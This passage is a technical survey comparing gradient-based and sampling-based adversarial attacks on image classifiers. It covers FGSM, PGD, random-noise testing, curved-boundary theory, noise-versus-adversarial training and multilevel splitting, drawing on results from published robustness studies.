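# Sampling-based and gradient-based adversarial attacks on neural networks compared

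## What the attacks are and what access they need

An adversarial attack on a neural network makes a small change to an input so that the network gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, networks that take an image and return one label from a fixed list. In a well-known demonstration, a classifier labels a slightly altered photograph of a hog as an airliner, with high confidence. The altered image is an adversarial example, an input that the classifier gets wrong although it is close to one the classifier gets right. According to the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency, NIST (2025), two research groups independently found in 2013 that gradient optimisation produces such examples for both linear models and neural networks.

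Attacks differ mainly in how they search for a change to the input. A gradient-based attack uses the network's weights to compute the direction of change that most increases the network's error. A sampling-based attack draws candidate changes from a noise distribution and uses the network's outputs to choose which to keep, reweight or move. Researchers use both kinds to break systems and to measure a classifier's robustness.

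### The classifier, its loss and its margin

A classifier with K classes computes a score z_k(x) for each class k from an input x and predicts the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). If y is the true class, the usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, L(x, y) = −log p_y, which grows as p_y falls.

The margin is the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score, M(x) = max_{k≠y} z_k(x) − z_y(x). The classifier is wrong when the margin is positive.

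A high loss does not guarantee a positive margin. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two altered versions of the same image in a ten-class problem. In the first, the true class has a probability of 30.25% and the strongest wrong class has 20.24%, so the attack fails with a loss of 1.196. In the second, the true class has 34.74% and a wrong class has 57.45%, so the attack succeeds even though the loss is lower, at 1.057. The first change took more probability from the true class but spread it over many wrong ones. This cannot happen with only two classes, because the loss is then log(1 + exp(M)), which always rises with the margin M.

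### The attack problem, FGSM and PGD

The attacker tries to maximise the loss L(x′, y) over all inputs x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed, as measured by a chosen norm. Under the L-infinity norm, it limits the change to any single pixel value, and a common choice for small colour images is 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 256-level scale. Under the L2 norm, it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. An untargeted attack can produce any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen in advance. Some attacks instead look for the smallest change that causes an error.

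In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues concede that such norm limits poorly reflect what real attackers can do. They defend the limits as a well-defined test, arguing that a model that fails it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step:

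x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget ε, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. The method is motivated by linear models. If a linear model has n weights of average magnitude m, this step shifts its output by εmn, so the effect on the output grows with the number of pixels while the change to each pixel stays at ε. For logistic regression, FGSM gives the exact worst case. At ε = 0.25, it raised the error of a model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

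Deep networks are not linear, so the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each:

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(x_t, y)))

Here Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. Under L-infinity, this means clipping each pixel.

Two steps on a toy image show the difference. The image has two pixels, both at 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier has two classes and the margin M = −0.15 + 2u + v − 20v², where u and v are the changes to the first and second pixel. The clean image has a margin of −0.15, so the classifier gets it right. The attack can change each pixel by at most 0.10 and uses a step size of 0.08. The gradient of the margin is (2, 1 − 40v), and since there are two classes, the gradient of the loss has the same signs.

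The gradient at the clean image is (2, 1). Both signs are positive, so PGD moves the image to (0.58, 0.58), where the margin is −0.038 and the label is still correct. The gradient there is (2, −2.2), so the second pixel is now too high. The next step gives (0.66, 0.50), and because the first pixel is now 0.16 from its starting value, the projection cuts it back to 0.60. At (0.60, 0.50) the margin is +0.05 and the classifier is wrong. FGSM, which uses only the gradient at the clean image, moves directly to (0.60, 0.60), where the margin is −0.05 and the attack fails. The worst input is (0.60, 0.525), with a margin of 0.0625, which PGD has not found either.

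### What the attacker can see

Computing a gradient requires white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the weights and can run backpropagation through the network. NIST defines the term more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data and the model's hyperparameters. Its black-box category covers attackers who can only submit inputs and read the outputs. These attackers may have score access, which shows them the class scores or probabilities, or label-only access, which shows them only the predicted class. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2026) uses the terms open-box and closed-box instead of white-box and black-box.

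These levels of access are nested. Anyone with the weights can compute the scores, and anyone with the scores can determine the label, so an attack that needs only the label also works on a model whose weights are public. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defender should assume an attacker with full knowledge, since a model that resists every such attacker also resists those who know less, while the reverse does not hold.

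An attacker without the weights can still use gradients through a transfer attack. They train or obtain a substitute network, attack it with gradients, and submit the resulting input to the target. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) argue in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that this requires a cumbersome substitute and access to the training data, and that defenders can guard against it.

### Four uses of sampling

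The simplest sampling-based attack adds random noise to an input. The attacker draws perturbations from a fixed distribution, runs the classifier on each perturbed input, and counts the errors. Each draw is independent of earlier results, and the attacker needs only the classifier's predicted labels. The method can also be used to estimate how often noise causes errors and as a baseline for judging other attacks.

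Other methods steer a set of candidate inputs, called particles, towards rare failures. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses multilevel splitting, which keeps and copies the particles with the highest margins to reach a rare event through a series of less rare ones. The method needs no gradients, but it does need scores, because labels alone don't distinguish which of two correctly classified particles is nearer to failure.

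Random sampling can also replace the gradient in the search for a single adversarial example. Natural evolution strategies (NES) estimate a direction by weighting random perturbations by the loss they cause, while consensus-based optimization (CBO) moves particles towards a loss-weighted average of their positions. Random search, a cruder method, proposes a random change and, in the version that *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes, keeps it if the true-class score falls. These methods all address the same attack problem as PGD, but use scores instead of derivatives. *BlackboxBench* (2023) states the score-access version as maximising the margin within the budget. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues needs only labels. It starts from a heavily altered image that the classifier already gets wrong and walks randomly towards the original, rejecting any step that restores the correct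 label.

Some sampling-based attacks also use gradients. They define a probability distribution that favours adversarial inputs and use gradients to draw samples from it, so they need white-box access, as PGD does. *A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning* (2020) describes one such sampler, which produces a sequence of adversarial examples, whereas most attacks produce one. Langevin samplers also belong to this group. PGD often starts at a random point inside the budget, but it is not sampling-based, because it uses the gradient to search from there.

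| Method family | Access needed | What it returns | Unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM and PGD | Weights | One example per run | Forward and backward passes |
| Blind noise | Labels | An estimated probability, and any failing draws | Queries |
| Particle simulation of rare failures | Scores | A probability and many examples | Queries |
| NES, CBO and random search | Scores | One example | Queries |
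| Random walks along the decision boundary | Labels | One example | Queries |
| Samplers guided by gradients | Weights | Many examples; in some methods a probability | Forward and backward passes |

A query is one forward pass of the model on one input. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass and a backward pass, so 20 steps of PGD take about 40 passes, and a fair comparison has to count both kinds. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) counts both in AttackBench, its benchmark of gradient attacks. An attacker without the model's weights cannot run backward passes on it. *Revisiting derivative-free optimization algorithms in the context of black-box adversarial attacks* (Royer, 2026) therefore compares attacks by the number of function evaluations, which optimisers in this setting usually treat as resource-intensive.

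### Does a failure exist, and how common are failures?

PGD and NES try to find at least one input within the budget that the classifier gets wrong. Blind noise and particle simulation can also estimate the failure probability, which is the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong when noise around the clean input follows a stated distribution. In the two-pixel example, at least one such error exists within the budget. Under uniform noise within the budget, the margin is positive on about 5.8% of the square of allowed changes, so the failure probability is about 5.8% and about one blind draw in 17 would find an error.

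On real classifiers the two answers can differ greatly. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both on ResNet-18, a common image network, trained on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. With ordinary training, the network classified 94.85% of clean test images correctly, but none after 20 steps of PGD. *PRBench* also added uniform noise of up to 8/255 per pixel to the images the network had classified correctly, with 100 draws per image, and the network classified 97.64% of these noisy copies correctly. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples generated against it, raised accuracy under PGD from zero to 49.46%. The share of noisy copies classified correctly had much less room to rise, and it reached 99.63%.

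A failure probability also depends on the noise distribution. At a radius of 0.12, the ordinary network kept its correct answer on 47.07% of uniform draws but only 30.6% of Gaussian draws.

Webb and colleagues argue for measuring how often a network fails rather than asking only whether a counterexample exists. Finding one counterexample doesn't show how robust the network is, and proving that none exists takes too much computation for large networks. Most applications tolerate some risk, so it is enough to show that failures are rarer than a set threshold. This argument is good when errors come from sensor noise or weather, but weak against an attacker, who does not pick perturbations at random. Random testing can also miss rare accidental errors. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion trials, where a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance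 of catching a failure. They therefore recommend deliberate attacks, since a system that a strong adversary cannot break is unlikely to break by chance.

### What success and failure prove

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists. Anyone can check that the altered input is within the budget and misclassified, however the attacker found it. A failed attack does not by itself prove that no such input exists. FGSM failed on the two-pixel image even though the classifier was wrong on 5.8% of the allowed square. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), whose *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* established PGD as the usual test, wrote that "We can never be certain" that an attack has found the most damaging example. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs a model still classifies correctly after an attack, is therefore only an upper bound on the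 true worst-case figure, and a better attack can lower it.

Attacks fail for many reasons unrelated to the model's robustness. The attack may use the wrong loss, as in the ten-class example. The model may suffer from gradient masking, which makes its gradients useless to the attacker even though adversarial examples still exist. The attack's code may also be poor. Cinà and colleagues scored attacks by how close they came to the best results of all the attacks tested. Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another.

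Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a way to tell whether an attack failed because it was weak or because the model was robust. They keep all of a defended network except its last layer, and train a new last layer to separate points well inside the budget from points on its edge. The new classifier therefore has a known adversarial example within the budget, and they run the original attack to see whether it finds one. They also try blind noise, with about as many draws as the attack makes queries, to check that the task is not trivial. For 11 of 13 published defences, the attack that the defence's designers had used failed this test.

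A failed attack can be some evidence that a network is robust if the search was thorough. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that other gradient attacks would do little better, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

Testing with blind noise and finding no errors gives only a weak upper bound on how often such noise causes an error. If 100 independent draws all leave the label correct, the failure probability is below about 3% with 95% confidence, because at any higher rate the chance of 100 correct labels in a row would be under 5%. Even then, there may be an adversarial example that PGD would find in a few steps.

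## Plain random noise: theory and measurement

An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier can keep the same prediction on almost 98% of noisy copies and still misclassify every image under PGD. Most of this gap comes from the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, and the classifier's prediction may depend strongly on one particular combination of small changes to them. An attacker can use the gradient to find that combination. Random noise is spread across 3,072 independent directions, so very little of it lies along any one of them.

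### A flat decision boundary

The effect is easiest to calculate when the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, so that the inputs the classifier gets wrong fill the half-space on the far side. If the boundary lies at a Euclidean distance r from the clean image, and n is the unit vector pointing straight at it, then a perturbation δ causes an error when its component in that direction, n·δ, exceeds r.

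Now add Gaussian noise, which changes each of the d input values by an independent normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. In high dimensions, almost every draw has a length close to σ√d. Its component along n, however, is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, because this noise has the same distribution in every direction. The failure probability is therefore Φ(−r/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the typical length of the noise is c times the distance to the boundary, then σ√d = cr, and

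failure probability = Φ(−√d / c)

For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55.4, which gives these values:

| Noise length ÷ distance to boundary (c) | Failure probability | Average draws per error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10⁻⁶⁶⁹ | about 10⁶⁶⁹ |
| 5 | 7 × 10⁻²⁹ | about 10²⁸ |
| 10 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 67 million |
| 20 | 0.3% | about 360 |
| 55.4 | 16% | about 6 |

A gradient attack on the same boundary needs only one step, because the gradient of the margin points along n and a step slightly longer than r in that direction causes an error. Plain random draws cannot measure the smallest probabilities in the table, so researchers estimate such probabilities with particle simulation.

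A similar gap appears under the L-infinity norm. FGSM shifts the output of a linear model by εmd if all d weights have the same magnitude m. If the noise on each value is uniform between −ε and ε, its effects mostly cancel, and the shift has a standard deviation of only εm√(d/3). For d = 3,072, the FGSM shift is 96 times that standard deviation. Even if ε is 30 times the smallest value at which FGSM causes an error, random noise must shift the output by at least 3.2 standard deviations to cause one, which happens in about 0.07% of draws.

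### Curved boundaries

Real networks have curved boundaries, so this calculation may only partly apply to them. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) examined how far one must travel from an image in a random direction, forwards or backwards, before the label changes, and compared this distance with r, the distance to the nearest error in any direction.

If the boundary is flat, a line in a random direction v crosses it at distance r / |n·v|. Since |n·v| is typically around 1/√d, this distance is on the order of r√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, the median distance is about 82r.

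Fawzi and colleagues also studied what they call semi-random noise. Here the attacker receives m random directions and may look for the shortest successful perturbation that combines them. With m = 1 this is a single random line, and with m = d it is the full attack problem. Their first theorem assumes an affine classifier, one whose class scores are all weighted sums of the input values plus a constant. For L classes, it gives

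√ζ₁ · √(d/m) · r ≤ shortest perturbation within the m directions ≤ √ζ₂ · √(d/m) · r

with a probability above 1 − 2(L+1)δ. The correction factors ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and on the chosen δ, but not on d. For δ = 0.05 and m of at least 250, both lie between 0.8 and 1.3, so √(d/m) is close to exact. For a single direction, the formulas leave a much wider range. On a CIFAR-10 image with δ = 0.05, the crossing lies somewhere between 17r and about 1,800r, and with two classes the theorem guarantees this with a probability of only 70%.

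The √(d/m) law also shows how quickly the required perturbation shrinks once the attacker can optimise over several random directions. With about 31 directions for a CIFAR-10 image, or 1% of its dimensions, the shortest successful perturbation is only about ten times r. In complex images, a change of that size may still be invisible.

The second theorem allows a smooth, curved boundary between two classes. For each point on the boundary and each side of it, Fawzi and colleagues take the largest ball that touches the boundary at that point and stays on that side. Let R be the smallest radius among all these balls, so that a large R means a nearly flat boundary. If R is at least 5ζ₂(d/m)r, the bounds for the flat case still hold with a probability above 1 − 4δ, once the lower bound is lowered by at most 12.5% and the upper bound is raised by at most 45%. With more than two classes, only the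 boundaries close enough to the image have to meet this condition.

This condition is strict. For a CIFAR-10 image with δ = 0.05 and m = 250, R must be about 79 times the distance to the boundary. For a single random direction, R must be about 17 million times that distance, which means the boundary must be practically flat. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. Fawzi and colleagues found that their estimates closely matched the behaviour of several state-of-the-art deep networks, and they took this as evidence that these networks' boundaries curve little near the data.

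### From errors in noise to the nearest error

The half-space formula also works in the other direction. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ, the boundary must lie at a distance of

r = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) used this formula to argue that adversarial examples are not surprising. At σ = 0.1, an error rate of 1% puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23 from the image. A typical draw of this noise has a similar length in three dimensions, 0.17, but a length of 5.54 in 3,072 dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, a 1% error rate therefore implies an error more than 20 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy is.

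Ford and colleagues tested whether neural networks follow the formula. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network made errors on 1% of random noise draws, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. They did this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained either normally or on Gaussian noise, and for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. (ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.) Most images lay close to the line that the formula predicts. The adversarially trained network departed from the line most, and its nearest errors were farther away than predicted.

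The agreement is only approximate for individual images. An ImageNet network labeled 0.1% of the noisy copies of one panda photograph as a particular dog breed. The formula predicts this error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found it at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a different error at a distance of only 0.024. An error rate under noise can therefore indicate that adversarial examples are nearby, but some can be much closer than the predicted distance.

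Ford and colleagues also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that requires no assumption about the classifier. If the noise is Gaussian with the same variance in every direction and the error rate μ is below one half, the median distance from noisy copies of an image to their nearest errors is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The median equals this bound when the errors fill a half-space. At σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, at least half of all noisy copies therefore lie within 0.23 of an error, whatever the network. Raising the median to 0.5 would require an error rate below about 3 in 10 million.

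The theorem does not cover the clean image itself, which could be unusually far from or close to the nearest error. When Ford and colleagues ran 200 steps of PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each image, all five networks came close to the theoretical limit. They concluded that adversarial training had moved errors away from noisy CIFAR-10 images mainly by lowering the error rate under noise. They also found that tests with noise could distinguish defences that work from those that only make gradients vanish.

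### Why noise tests miss adversarial examples

A high error rate under noise thus suggests that there are adversarial examples nearby. A low error rate gives much less information. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove this for a series of increasingly general cases in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*.

They first show that, for a fixed image near a locally flat decision boundary, the chance of a random perturbation causing an error falls exponentially with the dimension. They then consider a linear classifier and two classes of data, under a mild condition that excludes degenerate distributions. With high probability, the classifier is accurate and resists large random perturbations, but a very small gradient-based perturbation can fool it. The same perturbation is also likely to fool the classifier on other inputs of the same class. Versions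 of these results hold for curved boundaries and arbitrary data distributions.

These theorems are consistent with the formula of Ford and colleagues, which does not contain the dimension, because the two papers hold different quantities fixed as the dimension grows. Sutton and colleagues fix the length of the noise relative to the distance to the boundary, so c is constant and Φ(−√d/c) shrinks exponentially. Ford and colleagues fix σ, the noise on each pixel value, so the length of the noise grows with √d and the failure probability stays the same.

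Sutton and colleagues also describe an exception in which typical inputs move ever closer to the boundary as the dimension grows, and random noise continues to cause errors at a steady rate. Random noise fails to reveal adversarial examples only when there is some gap between the data and the boundary, and a useful classifier needs such a gap.

Their experiments measured the effect on real images. They divided three image collections into two-class problems, trained a network for each, and attacked each image with a gradient method. For each successful attack, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball whose radius was 2, 5 or 10 times the attack's length. They also tested two ready-made ImageNet networks at 10 times the attack length. The table gives the medians over the two-class problems for test images, and the results for the ImageNet validation images.

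| Data and network | Images the attack fooled | Of these, fooled by any of 2,000 draws at 2× | At 5× | At 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07% | – | – | 1.4% |

The low figures for ImageNet fit the theory, since its images have about 50 times as many dimensions as those in CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure at 10 times the attack length is much higher than a flat boundary would produce. With a failure probability of 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ per draw, 2,000 draws should fool the network on about 0.003% of images, but they fooled it on 40.57%. One likely reason is that the gradient attack did not find the nearest error, so the noise was more than 10 times as long as the true distance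 to the boundary. Another is that the boundary may curve towards the image in many directions. The half-space formula explains why noise is much weaker than a gradient attack, but it does not accurately predict a particular network's failure probability.

### A search with 700,000 draws

*How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (Rossolini, 2026) found that random noise fooled a ResNet-50 on far fewer images than gradient attacks did, even with 700,000 random perturbations per image. The rates became similar only at large perturbation budgets. The study used correctly classified images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and tested a range of budgets. At each budget, it sampled perturbations uniformly, all of the same L-infinity size, and counted the search as successful if any of them caused an error. It compared these results with FGSM, PGD and two other gradient attacks.

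The half-space formula shows that finding no errors in such a search would prove little. If 700,000 draws of Gaussian noise cause no error, the failure probability is below about 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence. If the boundary is flat, the nearest error is then at least 4.45σ away. The noise has length σ√d, so this minimum distance is about 8% of the noise length for a CIFAR-10 image and 1.1% for a 224 × 224 ImageNet image. With 100 error-free draws, the minimum distance for CIFAR-10 is 3.4% of the noise length. If the boundary is not flat, the test guarantees no minimum distance.

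### Noise biased towards an attack

Rossolini's main question was whether a successful attack reveals anything about the risk from noise. An attack might point to a wide region of errors, which noise could also reach, or to an isolated spot. To measure this, he draws noise that leans towards the attack. If v is the direction of the attack's perturbation, scaled to length 1, he samples

ξ ~ N(κv, I)

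which is Gaussian noise with its mean moved a distance κ along v. He then rescales the draw to the size of the original perturbation, adds it to the clean image and counts the errors. The share of draws that cause an error is the directional perturbation risk. (The first version of the paper, five days earlier, used the name "noisy risk". The revision changed the term but left the main results as they were.)

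At κ = 0, the noise has no preferred direction. As κ grows, the draws concentrate around the attack direction v until they reproduce the attack. The average cosine of the angle between a draw and v is about κ/√(d + κ²), so the bias dominates once κ is well above √d. Rossolini chose κ = d^(1/4) as a reference value at which the draws should still resemble plain noise. This is about 20 for ImageNet and 7 for CIFAR-10. At this value, a typical ImageNet draw is about 87 degrees from v, compared with 90 degrees for unbiased noise. He describes the choice as convenient rather than optimal.

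He also built the directional noisy (DN) attack to score high on this measure. In each of its ten steps, it draws ten noisy inputs around the current perturbation, computes the gradient at each one, and moves along the average gradient with momentum. Like PGD, it needs the network's weights, but it computes 100 gradients per image, compared with 20 for PGD with 20 steps. The experiment compares only gradient attacks, so it does not test whether sampling alone can find such examples.

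MI-FGSM is an iterative version of FGSM with momentum, and PGN adds noise and a penalty on the curvature of the loss. The results below are for 2,000 ImageNet images, with a ResNet-50 and an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

| Attack | Attack success | Errors from biased noise at κ = d^(1/4) | κ needed for 25% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DN | 99.0% | 10.6% | 41 |
| FGSM | 92.9% | 9.4% | 52 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 7.9% | 54 |
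| PGN | 100% | 6.1% | 67 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 99.9% | 2.6% | 153 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 1.5% | 244 |

PGD with 20 steps fooled the network on essentially every image, but noise biased towards its perturbations caused an error on only 1.5% of draws. FGSM, a much weaker attack, had a noise score six times as high, and extra steps lowered PGD's score. DN and FGSM also scored higher than PGD on three other ImageNet networks and under L2 budgets, although extra steps raised PGD's score slightly at the larger L2 budget. On a vision transformer at 4/255, PGD with 20 steps succeeded on 99.7% of images with a noise score of 0.9%, while DN succeeded on 78.2% with a score of 4.5%. DN had less of an advantage on CIFAR-10. For a ResNet-32 at 4/255, Rossolini reports a score of 6.7% for the best version of DN and 5.6% for MI-FGSM.

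Rossolini concludes that PGD exploits extremely narrow regions of errors, and that attack success alone can mislead about the effect of noise. The warning about attack success is well supported. The claim about narrow regions is less certain, because a flat boundary can also produce a low score, even though the errors beyond it fill a half-space. If v points straight at a flat boundary, the share of errors is Φ(κ − √(d + κ²)/c), where c is again the length of the noise divided by the distance to the boundary. For an ImageNet image at the reference κ, this share is practically zero when c = 10 and reaches one half only when c is about 20. However, the gap between DN and PGD on the same images does show that PGD's direction is not the one in which noise would cause the most errors.

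The L-infinity scores are also harder to interpret because Rossolini rescales each draw until its largest pixel change equals the attack's, which leaves most other changes much smaller. For an ImageNet image, the typical change is only about a fifth of the budget, while FGSM changes every pixel by the full budget. The L2 results don't have this problem. At an L2 budget of 2, the ResNet-50 made errors on 26.6% of draws biased towards the DN attack and 6.9% of those biased towards PGD with 20 steps.

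Noise at the reference κ is also much more likely to cause an error than plain noise. In the flat CIFAR-10 example with c = 10, the probability of an error is 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ under plain noise and 97% at κ = d^(1/4). Noise at this κ is still about 82 degrees from the attack direction, but in 3,072 dimensions plain noise almost never comes that close. The scores therefore should not be read as failure rates under plain noise, though they may still help to rank images. Rossolini found that the images with the most errors at low κ tended to be those with the most errors under plain noise, but this correlation fell quickly as κ rose. At κ = 5, the network had little confidence in its original answer for most of the high-risk images.

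### Training against noise or against attacks

If noise and attacks expose such different weaknesses, training against one may not help with the other. Zhang and colleagues tested this in *PRBench* with 229 models, covering 13 training methods, ten network designs and seven image collections. They measured accuracy under noise and several gradient attacks. The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise columns count only images that the network classified correctly without noise.

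| Training method | Clean accuracy | Correct under uniform noise, 8/255 | Correct under uniform noise, 0.12 | Accuracy after 20 PGD steps | Seconds per training pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0.05% | 3 |
| Worst noise draws (CVaR) | 89.91% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 33.45% | 61 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 49.46% | 30 |

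Training on uniform noise adds one random perturbation to each training image. CVaR (conditional value at risk) draws 20 perturbations per image and concentrates on those with the highest loss. Adversarial training did better than both under noise, especially at 0.12, which is almost four times the budget used in training. It also did better when the noise-trained networks had been trained on exactly the noise used in the test. Under Gaussian noise at 0.12, adversarial training gave 91.54% accuracy, compared with 70.46% for training on Gaussian noise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally provides robustness to noise "for free", and suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods.

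This conclusion depends on leaving out the images that a network gets wrong without any noise. Adversarial training adds many of these, lowering clean accuracy by 11 percentage points. If those images count as errors under noise too, the adversarially trained network is correct on 83.5% of noisy copies at 8/255, compared with 92.6% after ordinary training and 93.3% after training on uniform noise. At 0.12, adversarial training reaches 79.5% and uniform-noise training 66.4%, but training on Gaussian noise matches adversarial training at 79.6%. If only mild noise and no attacker is expected, noise training is the better choice in this comparison, and it takes a tenth as long as adversarial training.

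Theory also gives some support for treating the two goals separately. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that, for certain classes of problems, a learner can make failures under noise arbitrarily rare with no more data than ordinary learning needs and almost no loss of accuracy, whereas robustness to every perturbation can require an arbitrarily large amount of data and reduce accuracy. The result does not establish that image classification is one of these problems.

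*PRBench* shows that robustness to noise does not imply robustness to attack. A large vision transformer with ordinary training kept 99.3% of its answers under uniform noise at 8/255, but its accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, was zero. Training the same network on noise raised the share of answers it kept to 99.5%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack remained zero. The CVaR network's accuracy was 33.45% after 20 steps of PGD but zero under a different gradient attack, which found errors that PGD had missed.

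It is less clear how far noise training moves the boundary. Ford and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise increased the average distance to the nearest error, though by less than adversarial training did. Sutton and colleagues found that training on even large random perturbations considerably lowered accuracy and did not significantly reduce the number of images on which their attack succeeded. These findings are compatible if the errors move away from the images but remain within reach of the attack.

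If no perturbation within the budget causes an error, noise confined to the same budget cannot cause one either. A single error from such noise therefore proves that a successful attack within the budget exists. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so the guarantee does not cover draws that exceed the budget. A failed attack does not establish the guarantee, because it may have missed a perturbation that causes an error.

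A successful attack, however, is weak evidence that random noise will also change a network's answer. PGD still fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-18 on about 34% of all test images, but the network kept its answer on 99.63% of noisy copies.

### Searching for the worst noise

The noise distribution that a deployed system will face may be unknown. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore search for the distribution that causes the most errors within a given budget, and use accuracy under it as a cautious score.

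They prove that this score lies between the accuracy under the worst perturbation and the accuracy under any fixed noise distribution in the set they search. If the set includes every possible distribution, the worst one places all its probability on an adversarial example, and the score equals worst-case accuracy. The result is therefore informative only if the set excludes such distributions, and how low the score goes depends on exactly which distributions are excluded.

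In practice, Wang and colleagues use a mixture of a few Gaussian distributions, which a small network can adjust to the image, the label or both. They draw noise at low resolution, enlarge it to the image's size and keep it within the budget. They train the mixture on the classifier's margin, using gradients that pass through the classifier, so fitting the noise requires white-box access. Measuring the final score requires only random draws and predicted labels.

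One experiment compared uniform noise, learned noise and ten steps of PGD on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. The figures below cover only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. The learned noise is the version that adapts to the label, which caused the most errors of the learned versions.

| L-infinity budget | Correct under uniform noise | Correct under learned noise | Correct after 10 PGD steps |
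|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 99.71% | 95.57% | 34.91% |
| 8/255 | 99.30% | 86.51% | 6.33% |
| 16/255 | 97.26% | 64.88% | 0.05% |

At 8/255, learned noise causes errors about 19 times as often as uniform noise, so a score based on uniform noise can seriously understate the risk from other disturbances of the same maximum size. But learned noise still fools the network much less often than PGD does. PGD computes a separate perturbation for each test image, while the mixture is fitted to training images and has to work on new ones.

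The learned scores are also higher than the true minimum. In theory, noise that can adapt to each image should cause at least as many errors as noise that cannot, because it can always ignore the image. At 16/255, however, the network kept 84.17% of its answers under noise that adapted to the image and only 73.25% under noise that did not adapt to anything, so the search had not found the worst image-dependent noise. The search also seems to have missed worse noise on a larger network, ResNet-50, where the score was 86.81% when the mixture used ResNet-50's own image features but 80.12% when it used features from the smaller ResNet-18. Wang and colleagues present their score as a conservative estimate of a model's minimum robustness, but it is an upper bound on that minimum because the search can miss worse distributions.

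## Particle simulation of rare misclassifications

Plain sampling becomes impractical when failures are very rare. If a network has failure probability p and a tester draws n independent noisy copies of an image, the resulting estimate has a relative error (its standard deviation divided by p) of

√((1 − p) / (np))

The number of queries needed to estimate p with a given relative error grows as 1/p. A relative error of 10% requires about 100/p queries, so if the network misclassifies one noisy copy in 10 billion (p = 10⁻¹⁰), the estimate requires about 10¹² queries for a single image.

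Particle simulation reaches such failures with far fewer queries by moving through inputs that are progressively closer to failing. Engineers use the method to estimate how likely a structure is to collapse and call it subset simulation, while statisticians call it adaptive multilevel splitting. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) treats these as two names for one method. Webb and colleagues adapted the method to neural networks.

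### Adaptive multilevel splitting

The method places a series of levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0 below the margin at which the classifier fails. An input with a margin above zero is also above every lower level, so the failure probability is a product:

P(M ≥ 0) = P(M ≥ L₁) · P(M ≥ L₂ | M ≥ L₁) · … · P(M ≥ 0 | M ≥ L_{K−1})

The factors can all be large even if the product is tiny. Ten factors of 0.1 give 10⁻¹⁰, and a few thousand particles are enough to estimate a factor of 0.1. The algorithm sets the levels as it runs:

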